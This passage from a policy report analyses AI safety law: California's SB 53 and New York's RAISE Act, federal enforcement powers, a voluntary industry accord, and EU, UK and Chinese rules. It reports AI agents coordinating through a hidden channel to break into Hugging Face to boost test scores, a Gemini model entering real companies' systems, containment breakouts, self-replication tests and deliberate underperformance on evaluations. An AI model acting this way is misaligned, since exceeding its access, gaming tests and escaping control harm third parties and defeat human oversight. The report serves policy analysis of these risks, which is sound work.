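The reason is the law's definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if someone is hurt or killed. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if there are more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts only if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. A model that breaks into another company's computers, hurts nobody and does limited damage can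 easily fall outside all four.

New York uses the same definition, so its 72-hour deadline would not have helped. A better law would also cover near misses, as aviation safety reporting does, so that officials could learn from a small escape before a large one. Wiener told Pho that the narrower approach had been a mistake. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had earlier opposed (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

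The first prominent accusation under SB 53 concerned a developer's duty to follow its own framework. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its Astra models. The group said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Only the Attorney General can bring the case, which is fairly strong if the facts are right, because it depends on whether a document exists and not on how dangerous the model is.

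California Attorney General Rob Bonta said on 30 September that his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). In November he sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). The first accusation resembles SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But public nuisance is a much older legal claim that does not depend on SB 53, so the lawsuit alone is not evidence that the new law is being enforced.

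Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that how California handles such cases will matter beyond the state. By 1 January 2027, the state's emergency office must begin publishing yearly anonymised summaries of reported incidents, and its technology department must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer.

### One national standard or several state ones

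Supporters of a national standard usually argue that companies cannot sensibly follow 50 different rulebooks. A developer releases one model for the whole country, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rules for everyone, including people who cannot vote there. Conflicting rules hurt small companies most because they have fewer lawyers.

This argument is stronger for state AI laws in general than for the frontier laws. California and New York share most of their wording, and the heaviest duties don't apply to companies with revenue below $500 million. A developer that prepares its incident reports within 72 hours will normally meet California's 15-day deadline too. The burden could grow if more states add their own audits or registration fees, but so far it is small for companies above the revenue threshold.

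A better argument is that the federal government has more expertise. The NSA has its own classified tests of hacking ability, and the Energy Department employs nuclear weapons experts. A state emergency office has neither, and it cannot negotiate with China or Britain. A national law could also give federal testers the right to access unreleased models, which no state provides.

Supporters of state action reply that this national law does not exist. When Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been "unwilling" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Overriding state laws before passing a federal one would remove the country's only binding frontier safety duties and leave companies' voluntary promises in place. It would also reduce the pressure on Congress, since companies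 that dislike state laws have a good reason to ask for a federal one.

State laws also provide evidence about what works. Within SB 53's first year, the Hugging Face case exposed a flaw in the law's definition of an incident, which a federal bill could avoid. Some conservatives accept part of this reasoning. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

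The two aims are easier to combine than the preemption fight suggests. Both state laws let officials accept a federal incident reporting standard in place of the state's own if it is roughly as strict. A developer could then follow the federal rule, though New York would still require copies of its reports. Congress could go further and set a national minimum that states may exceed, as it has done in some environmental laws. This would protect people in the 47 states without a frontier AI law, though companies would still not have a single set of rules.

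### After the November elections

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take over in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, published on 7 December, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state AI laws to survive but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

Oversight is easier than legislation. From January, Democratic committee chairs can hold hearings and demand documents from agencies, including the unpublished framework for pre-release reviews, and they don't need the president's signature to do so. A bill needs his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto, and most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats therefore have to bargain with Republicans to pass legislation, and Republicans are likely to ask for preemption in return.

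Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire. Hawley, Durbin and Grassley would then have to reintroduce theirs.

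## What can the government do if a company breaks its promises?

As of early December 2026, no federal law requires an AI company to hire a safety auditor or show the government a model before release, so a company that skips either step faces no direct federal penalty. Officials could still use older powers to act against it indirectly, mainly if it makes a false claim, its model causes damage, or a release threatens national security.

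Two hypothetical cases show how far these powers go. In the first, one of the six companies that signed the September accord still has no auditor on 1 January 2027. In the second, a developer releases a frontier model without offering it for the review that Trump set up in June. The second company may not have broken any promise, because the review is voluntary and none of the accord's four layers mentions it.

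| Power | No auditor by the deadline | Release without review |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | Yes, if the company claims to have an auditor; doubtful if it says nothing | Only if the company claimed to take part in reviews |
| Defense Production Act | Could probably support a demand for information | Same |
| Export controls | No | Yes, if officials have a national security reason |
| Computer crime law | No | No, unless someone commits a crime with the model |
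| Securities law | Only if the company misled investors | Same |
| Federal contracts | Only if a contract includes the promise | Same, though agencies can buy elsewhere |
| Private lawsuits | Very unlikely without an injury | Only if the model harms somebody |

### False claims to customers and investors

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, even about promises that no law required them to make. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), an article from the law firm Kelley Drye, made this argument four days after the first White House commitments. The FTC had already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor or Privacy Shield, two schemes for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States. The FTC judges a claim by the overall impression it makes on a reasonable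 consumer, so vague wording protects a company less than it would in a contract dispute.

In those cases the companies claimed a status they did not have. A developer that advertises independent audits in January without having hired an auditor would be in much the same position. The government would find it much harder to pursue a developer that admits it needs until March, because that developer has broken a promise but hasn't hidden anything.

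The claim must also matter to customers. The International Center for Law & Economics, a free-market research group, notes that liability ordinarily requires a material statement, omission or promise that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers. A hospital might choose a model partly because someone audits its developer, but most people who use a chatbot probably would not. The group made this point in objecting to a proposed policy statement in which the FTC warned that companies could be deceiving consumers if they secretly distort their models' answers for ideological reasons. The agency is willing to apply deception law to AI, though this proposal focuses on bias.

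The FTC is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It opened the investigation in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026), and confirmed it on 30 September, the day after the accord. Ruberry's *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026) called the investigation the first major US regulatory action since the reports of rogue AI. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) reports that officials are looking for unfair or deceptive acts and could issue formal demands for information.

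Demanding documents may be the FTC's most useful tool in the auditor case. Besides investigating suspected violations, the agency can study a market by ordering companies to hand over documents. According to DLA Piper (2025), it usually sends these orders to five to ten firms and can go to court if one refuses. It could ask all six signatories for their audit contracts, which the accord does not require them to disclose. It does not use what it learns in such a study for law enforcement, so punishing a company would take a separate investigation. Even then, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It normally obtains an order against the company, often through a settlement, and seeks penalties if the company breaks it.

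Whether the FTC would act against a signatory depends partly on politics. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, attended the meeting that set the deadlines, so he knows what the companies agreed to. In September he warned that the people who operate a "rogue" AI are accountable for it (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*). But he would be punishing companies for breaking an agreement that the president has praised as self-policing. Duball noticed that Trump left the FTC off his list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

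Securities law works similarly but protects investors. A company that sells shares may not make materially false statements about its business, and both the Securities and Exchange Commission and shareholders can sue if it does. Anthropic's prospectus for its planned share sale warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of real-world harm from misaligned models. A general warning like this helps the company defend itself if something unexpected goes wrong, but it would be a poor defence if the company had told investors that outsiders audited its controls when nobody did. A missed deadline alone would matter only if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

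### National security powers and contracts

Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their largest models. Trump revoked Biden's executive order, but he could probably issue a new one under the act to ask whether a company has an auditor or what its tests found. The act mainly lets the government put its own purchases ahead of other customers' and collect information about industry. It does not clearly allow officials to make a company hire an auditor or delay a release. Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026 to get a model with fewer limits.

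Export controls are much stronger in the second case. A worldwide release makes a model available abroad, and in June the Commerce Department's controls led Anthropic to take two models offline. Congress has also exempted export control decisions from most of the court review that agencies ordinarily face. A company could still argue that officials had violated the Constitution. Such an argument succeeded in August, when Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. That ruling concerned speech, however, and skipping a review is not speech.

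The department needs a security or foreign policy reason to impose these controls. It could easily find one for a model that writes working attacks on software, but the lack of an auditor would not normally be enough.

The simplest way to make the promises binding is to write them into government contracts. An agency could require developers that sell to it to have an independent auditor and to submit new models for review. Breaking such a clause would be a breach of contract, and a company that knowingly gave a false assurance to get paid could owe triple damages under the False Claims Act. But this works only on companies that want to sell to the government, and officials may be reluctant to give up a model their agencies depend on.

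### Computer crime and the Hugging Face lawsuit

In Section 4 of the June order, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. Neither hypothetical company has done that. Even after an incident such as the Hugging Face breach, prosecutors would struggle to convict the developer, because the main federal hacking offences require intentional or knowing conduct. A company whose model escaped from a test can argue that it never intended the escape.

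A lawsuit in California now raises a similar question. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI over the breach on 29 September, the day of the accord. LASST is seeking an injunction but no damages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). It is suing on its own behalf, although Duball calls the case a class action. Hugging Face is not a party to the suit.

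The complaint alleges that about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel and that about 700 of them took part in the attack to get data that would improve their test scores. OpenAI had run the tests without the classifiers that normally stop dangerous cyber activity. LASST argues that this broke California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly accesses a system without permission or causes such access. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

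Since 1 January 2026, California law has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains. But LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, and the case may depend on this. LASST alleges that employees or officers either knew about the access or were wilfully blind to it, according to Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026). Switching off safeguards for a hacking test is evidence of carelessness, but it does not prove that anyone expected the agents to attack a real company.

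LASST must also show that it lost something because of the breach, and it says it had to divert staff and money to respond. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this part of the case is stronger than it may look.

If LASST wins, a court would order OpenAI not to access outside computers without authorisation. OpenAI promised almost the same thing in the accord, but if it disobeyed the order, the court could hold it in contempt. On 28 September, Florida's attorney general asked a court for a much broader order, which would temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further.

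Nobody could bring a comparable case over a missing auditor, because the delay alone does not injure anyone. But if an unaudited model later caused damage, the victims could use the delay as evidence that the company had skipped a precaution it had publicly agreed to take.

### Do companies keep voluntary promises?

The most detailed evidence comes from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They scored the 16 companies that had joined the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point for each indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met it. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76 per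 cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

| Company | Score (per cent) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83 |
| Anthropic | 80 |
| Google | 77 |
| Microsoft | 73 |
| Amazon, Meta | 67 |
| IBM | 53 |
| Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce | 50 |
| Cohere | 43 |
| Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37 |
| Apple | 13 |

(The paper's text gives Adobe 37 per cent, but its published averages work only if Adobe scored 50.)

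The companies' average score was 53 per cent. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where companies averaged 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The next weakest was offering rewards to outsiders who report flaws, at 34 per cent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because of their 2024 agreements with the AI Safety Institute.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company could protect its model weights well without disclosing how, and it had promised to publish information only under the commitment on public reporting. Other scores are probably too high. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images because they made no models that produce either. The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour, since the highest-scoring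 companies might have taken the same steps without them.

The September accord tells each company to "empower an internal team". The 2023 commitments included a promise to empower trust and safety teams, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had done so. OpenAI scored highest overall but did not get that point. In 2026 its models broke into Hugging Face, after the company had reportedly ignored staff concerns about security. Trust and safety teams do not necessarily handle model security, so the missed point is only loosely related to the break-in, but OpenAI's high overall score did not rule out a serious failure.

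The later evidence is mixed and consists of individual events, without scoring like the study's. In 2026 OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and twice paused some of its training. It also delayed another model in September over safety concerns, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Five developers have agreed to let CAISI test their models. But the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without the risk assessments it had promised, and Lotz cites reports of tens of thousands of possible cases of problematic behaviour by AI agents.

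Most of the good examples involved a request from officials or followed a public incident. Most of the failures happened inside the companies, where a precaution would have slowed the work and nobody outside was watching. An auditor is supposed to watch that internal work, so missing the December deadline would be more serious than turning in a document late.

### The argument for voluntary oversight

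Supporters say voluntary oversight is faster than law, draws on developers' expertise, encourages them to share bad news and does not keep new firms out. Burg and Worcester (2026), in *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*, quote Kevin Kong, the head of a technology firm, who expected most developers to take part and thought the government should not force private companies to do what it wants. David Sacks praised the June order for ruling out a new licensing system.

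There is good evidence that the accord is faster than federal rulemaking. Its first deadlines fall three months after the signing, whereas Biden's administration had not finished its rule on quarterly reports nearly 15 months after his order.

Cooperation has also produced results, such as the two previously unknown vulnerabilities that OpenAI and NIST found together. Engineers might have been slower to show federal testers a flaw they only half understood if doing so could have led to a fine. But legal duties and cooperation can coexist. Airlines must follow safety rules, yet pilots can report their own mistakes through a system that offers limited protection from penalties.

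Developers know their models best, but this makes their promises harder for outsiders to check, which weakens the expertise argument. Their expertise is a reason to consult them about rules and to pay for more federal testers.

The concern that a binding law would burden new firms has little support so far. Such a law can exempt small companies from its heaviest duties, as California's and New York's laws do. The framework for the voluntary review is unpublished, which is itself a barrier to entry.

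### The argument for binding rules

Critics reply that a company loses time to its rivals by being careful, faces no penalty for being careless, and does not have to publish anything that would show which it has been. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, told ABC News that "self-regulation efforts by big tech have been a proven failure" (*Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, expects companies to cut corners on safety.

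"Proven failure" overstates it, given what some developers have done without legal pressure. But the point about competition has support within the industry. In September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, said that the whole industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He could slow his own company, so his appeal to the others suggests he thought that acting alone would hurt his company too much or achieve too little.

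The Wang study supports the complaint about publication. Two years after the first promises, outsiders still could not tell whether most companies protected their model weights. The researchers recommended that future commitments be precise, tailored to each company's business and publicly verifiable. The December deadlines are more precise than the 2023 pledges, but the accord gives Nvidia, mainly a chipmaker, the same duties as OpenAI, and it does not require any company to publish its audit.

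Binding rules can fail too, as California's did when its definition of an incident left out the Hugging Face breach. On the evidence so far, voluntary promises are a good way to start quickly and find out what works, but a poor way to secure precautions that make a company lose its lead, such as independent audits and delays before release.

### Options in between

The Alliance for Secure AI wants Congress to write the June review into law and make it mandatory. This would settle the second hypothetical case, since releasing a model without review would become illegal. Congress could do this without creating a full licensing system by requiring developers to submit models for 30 days but giving officials no veto. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill takes a similar approach. But the agencies would need enough staff to finish on time, or the review would become an open-ended delay.

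Licensed auditors would address the first case. The House discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan provides for independent verification organisations, and the Federation of American Scientists has proposed accrediting outside evaluators. An auditor that approved weak controls to keep a client could lose its licence. But few people can audit a frontier model, and most of them work or have worked for developers. Strict conflict-of-interest rules could leave too few auditors, at least at first.

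Another approach is to protect companies from some lawsuits if they meet a safety standard. Children's privacy law offers a partial model, since a website that follows an industry programme approved by the FTC counts as complying with the main federal rules. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would shield AI developers from certain claims over professionals' use of their products if the developers published specified information about their models.

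Such an offer is attractive only if companies fear being sued, so a win for LASST would make it more valuable. Someone other than the company would have to set the standard. Under the accord each developer writes its own minimum standards, and legal protection for meeting those would reward the developers with the least demanding ones.

The most ambitious option is an agreement to limit the pace of development. Unlike an audit, it would directly address the competition that leads companies to rush. But rivals that agree to hold back a product may violate antitrust law, so AI companies have asked for exemptions. FTC Chair Ferguson doubts their sincerity because they are also asking for more safety regulation, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

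His suspicion is reasonable, because an agreed pause could also protect the leaders from newer competitors. But the two requests are consistent if each company is willing to slow down only if the others do. Congress could avoid much of the antitrust problem by setting the limit itself, for instance on the size of training runs or on a model's measured abilities. Officials would then need to verify that every developer was complying, including during training, which they cannot do under the current voluntary reviews.

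## How do the EU, the UK and China handle the same risks?

The European Union has binding safety duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, and its executive, the European Commission, has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Britain has no such law, and its AI Security Institute tests models that companies choose to share. China requires companies to register AI services before offering them to the public, but its binding rules deal mainly with the content of a model's answers and much less with hacking or loss of control.

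A hypothetical model helps to compare these systems. A large American company trained it with 6 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, and it is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Its training compute is six times the EU's threshold but only 60 per cent of California's.

### What the EU requires of the largest models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly regulates AI by how people use it, with stricter rules for uses such as hiring or medical devices. General-purpose models have their own rules, and the strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations.

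A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. The developer can argue that the model is not dangerous despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its Scientific Panel of independent experts. This is a useful safeguard against small but capable models. In California, only the legislature can change which models the law covers.

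Once a model is in the group, its developer has four main duties:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks it could cause
- report serious incidents, and any corrective measures, without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack

The Act does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model, but it goes further than Biden's 2023 order, which required developers to file reports but not to reduce any risk. It also applies to American and Chinese companies that offer their models in the EU. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were already on the market comply.

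### How the Code of Practice treats loss of control

The Act does not specify what a good risk assessment involves. The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to fill that gap. Following the Code is an accepted way to show compliance with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still comply with the Act and prove it some other way.

The Code requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Its definition of loss of control is very close to the one researchers use. In the United States, CAISI's mission allows work on loss of control but does not require it, and the June 2026 review does not include tests for it.

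Signatories have to assess a model's abilities, such as copying itself, evading human oversight and automating AI research, as well as its tendencies, such as deception. Evaluators must also allow for the fact that a model may deliberately do badly on a test. Each company decides in advance how much risk it will accept and writes this into a safety framework. It also gives a report on each new model, by the time the model goes on sale, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

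As under California's law, companies choose many of their own risk limits, but the AI Office sees their reasoning and can object if the limits are too loose. By contrast, an auditor under the September accord only has to confirm that a company's controls work as the company intended.

The Code also requires outside evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company cannot find anyone qualified. The second exception could be important because there are so few qualified evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of an AI Office workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence. The White House accord does not address either.

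The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. The five-day category expressly includes cyberattacks and a model's removal of its own weights. It applies even if nobody is hurt, so it fits an event like the Hugging Face breach much better than California's definition of an incident does.

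Most of the leading Western developers signed the Code. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Four of the six companies that later signed Trump's accord had already accepted more detailed safety promises in Europe. The other two were Nvidia, which was not on the list, and Meta.

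### The first months of enforcement

The Commission could not punish anyone for breaking these rules until 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists the new powers: the AI Office can demand documents (Article 91), get access to a model and evaluate it (Article 92), require corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101).

A fine can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, the limit would be €1.5 billion, while New York's highest penalty is $3 million per violation. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

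So far the AI Office has mostly asked for information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, found that the "simple" requests were not as simple as their title suggested. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, some of which concerned copyright.

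A second set of requests concerned the summer's incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and made formal demands. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, the Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what they had since changed. The Scientific Panel contributed some of the questions. The Commission calls these events "loss-of-control incidents", a label that US officials have generally avoided.

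No American agency can demand such an account for safety reasons. The Commission has not announced a fine, recall or formal finding against either company, so there is still little evidence that European enforcement changes what developers do.

### Whether the Act covers an escape during testing

The EU's AI Act generally does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market. Lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that the Act therefore does not cover the summer's incidents, because the agents escaped from tests. On 18 September, Google reported another case, in which a Gemini model entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model had guessed credentials that it treated as within the scope of the exercise.

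The EU's rules arguably still apply to a breakout during testing, because the duty to assess and reduce risk covers a model's whole life and the Code expects companies to start before release. A breakout is also evidence about how well a developer contains its other models, including those already on sale in Europe. The Commission seems to be using this argument when it asks about changes to risk assessment. The argument is strongest if the escaped model is closely related to one on the market, and weakest if it is an experimental model that the company never releases. Only a court ruling, or an amendment that ends the exemption when a test reaches somebody else's computers, can settle the point.

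It is also unclear how quickly the EU learned about the Hugging Face breach. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier Euractiv story that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. But 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from "a corporate blog post". Both could be true if OpenAI notified the EU after the post appeared.

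Staffing is another weakness. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and about 40 people worked on AI safety there in the autumn. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The Commission answers that a law backed by massive fines and possible bans is strong enough, as AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports. Fines give companies a reason to cooperate with a small office, but they don't help its staff notice what a 200-page risk report has missed.

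The EU has also loosened part of the Act. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The delays do not affect the systemic-risk duties, but they suggest that the EU is more worried about competitiveness than it was in 2024. Uuk, citing the New York Times, notes that the Commission's leaders had not decided whether to tighten the rules after the summer.

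### Britain tests models without a statute

Britain relies on expertise rather than on legal duties like the EU's. Ministers set up the AI Security Institute in 2023 within the government's science and technology department. No statute gives it powers, so it cannot demand a model, delay a launch or fine anyone. Developers let it test their models, often before release, under voluntary agreements. Its legal position is much the same as CAISI's, but in practice it is stronger, with a much larger budget and a longer record of publishing results about American models.

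Some of the institute's work deals directly with loss of control. In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, it reported that models' success rate on simplified tests of self-replication rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. The tests cover steps a model would need to copy itself to other computers, such as obtaining computing power. The results show ability under easy conditions, and the institute did not find that models were trying to escape.

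AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes how capable the model appears, how hard a task it can solve, and how fast the field seems to be advancing. AISI had already found in March 2026 that modest limits understate models' hacking ability. This matters for every tester that sets such limits, as CAISI does. An official who sets the limit too low could conclude that a model is safe to release when an attacker willing to pay for more computing time could get far more out of it.

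The UK government has promised AI legislation but has not passed any. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for Parliament, the government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. Lord Holmes, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, reintroduced his bill to create a new AI regulator in March 2025, but such bills rarely become law without the government's support.

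In September 2026, Members of Parliament were still asking whether safety testing before release should be legally mandatory. A House of Commons committee invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to address the question at a hearing on 13 October, according to the UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). The committee also planned to ask whether the companies would accept mandatory reporting of incidents such as deceptive behaviour, unauthorised replication and "evidence that human control may be failing". A law based on that list would cover near misses that California's law leaves out.

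Under the British approach, companies may show more to testers who cannot punish them, and the institute can change its methods without waiting for Parliament. But the approach works only as long as developers want to take part. The four companies the committee invited are all American, and Britain would have little leverage if one of them stopped sharing models or if the US government objected.

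### China registers services and labels their output

China controls what reaches its public most strictly. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the service in mainland China. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the system with other agencies. Officials can inspect a service, make the company explain its training data and algorithms, and order it to suspend the service.

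Under a technical standard from February 2024, companies preparing for the assessment were to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers had to be acceptable. The risks include threats to state power and "core socialist values", discrimination, and breaches of commercial secrecy and privacy. A national standard replaced that standard in November 2025. This kind of test can stop a chatbot from criticising the Communist Party, but it does not measure whether an agent can break into a company's network.

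Rules on labelling followed in September 2025. AI-generated text, images, sound and video need a noticeable label where people might otherwise be misled, and files also need a hidden label in their data. Platforms have to check uploads for these labels. The rules help against fraud and fake news but have almost nothing to do with controlling a model.

Chinese officials discuss loss of control, mostly in documents without legal force. The first AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2024, said that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. Version 2.0, published in September 2025 under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance, made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles. It says that AI must stay under human control and treats failure as a possible threat to human survival. This language is plainer than any in Trump's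 orders, but a company that ignores this part of the framework does not break a law.

China's main new legal rule of 2026 is an amendment to its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January. It adds the law's first article on AI, under which the state will support AI research, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article gives regulators a firmer basis for future rules but does not set a test or threshold for frontier models. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration also published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human companions. These deal with emotional dependence and the protection of children and elderly people, and would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

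China requires faster reporting of cyber incidents than anyone else. Since November 2025, network operators have had four hours to report a significant incident, or one hour if it affects critical infrastructure. The duty falls on the operator of the affected network, so if an AI agent broke out of a Chinese laboratory and into another company's network, that company would have to report the attack. It is less clear whether the laboratory would have to report that it had failed to contain the agent.

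Another gap is that registration applies to services for the Chinese public, while developers can publish a model's weights for anyone in the world to download. A system focused on what Chinese users read does little to keep hackers elsewhere from getting a model like Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

### One model under every set of rules

The EU would impose the strictest requirements on the hypothetical American model. At 6 × 10^25 operations, the model is well above the EU's threshold, so its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. The company could try to show that the model poses no systemic risk, but the model's skill at hacking would make that hard. Before releasing it in the EU, the company must test it for cyberattacks and loss of control, reduce the risks it finds and secure the weights. If the company signed the Code, it must also give the AI Office a report and, in most cases,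 use outside evaluators. It could avoid most of these duties by keeping the model out of the EU, but it would lose a very large market.

In Britain the company has no special duty to act. It would probably let the AI Security Institute test the model, since the leading developers usually have, and the institute would probably be very interested in the model's hacking skills. If the institute found something alarming, it could warn the company and other parts of government, but the company could still release the model immediately.

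Chinese rules would not apply to the model if the company kept it out of mainland China, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with theirs. To offer it there, the company would have to register the service and pass the content tests. Regulators would probably be more concerned about the model's answers on Taiwan than about its ability to attack a bank.

In the US, the model falls below the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, so neither law's duties for new frontier models apply to it. Both laws count later training, so another 4 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning would bring the model to that threshold. The federal review depends on the NSA's classified cyber test rather than on training compute. Even if the model exceeds the test's threshold, the company can choose not to take part in the review.

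CAISI could still test the model if the company has an agreement with CAISI. If the company signed the September accord, it has also promised to monitor the model and keep it from hacking in unintended ways. But only the EU could fine the company for skipping a risk assessment of the American model.

### Why the choice of trigger matters

Such a model would not be unusual. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 operations in training. These included some that advanced the frontier, and many used considerably less. According to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic's figure includes the reinforcement learning after the main training run, so it does not omit a large part of the work.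 A reply to the post points out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

Laws that start at 10^26 operations can therefore miss very capable models, including some from a leading company. When California chose that number in 2025, it was a reasonable guess at where the most dangerous models would be, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. If the computing power needed falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 1.8 × 10^26 operations one year takes 6 × 10^25 the next, and the law no longer covers it even though it is no safer.

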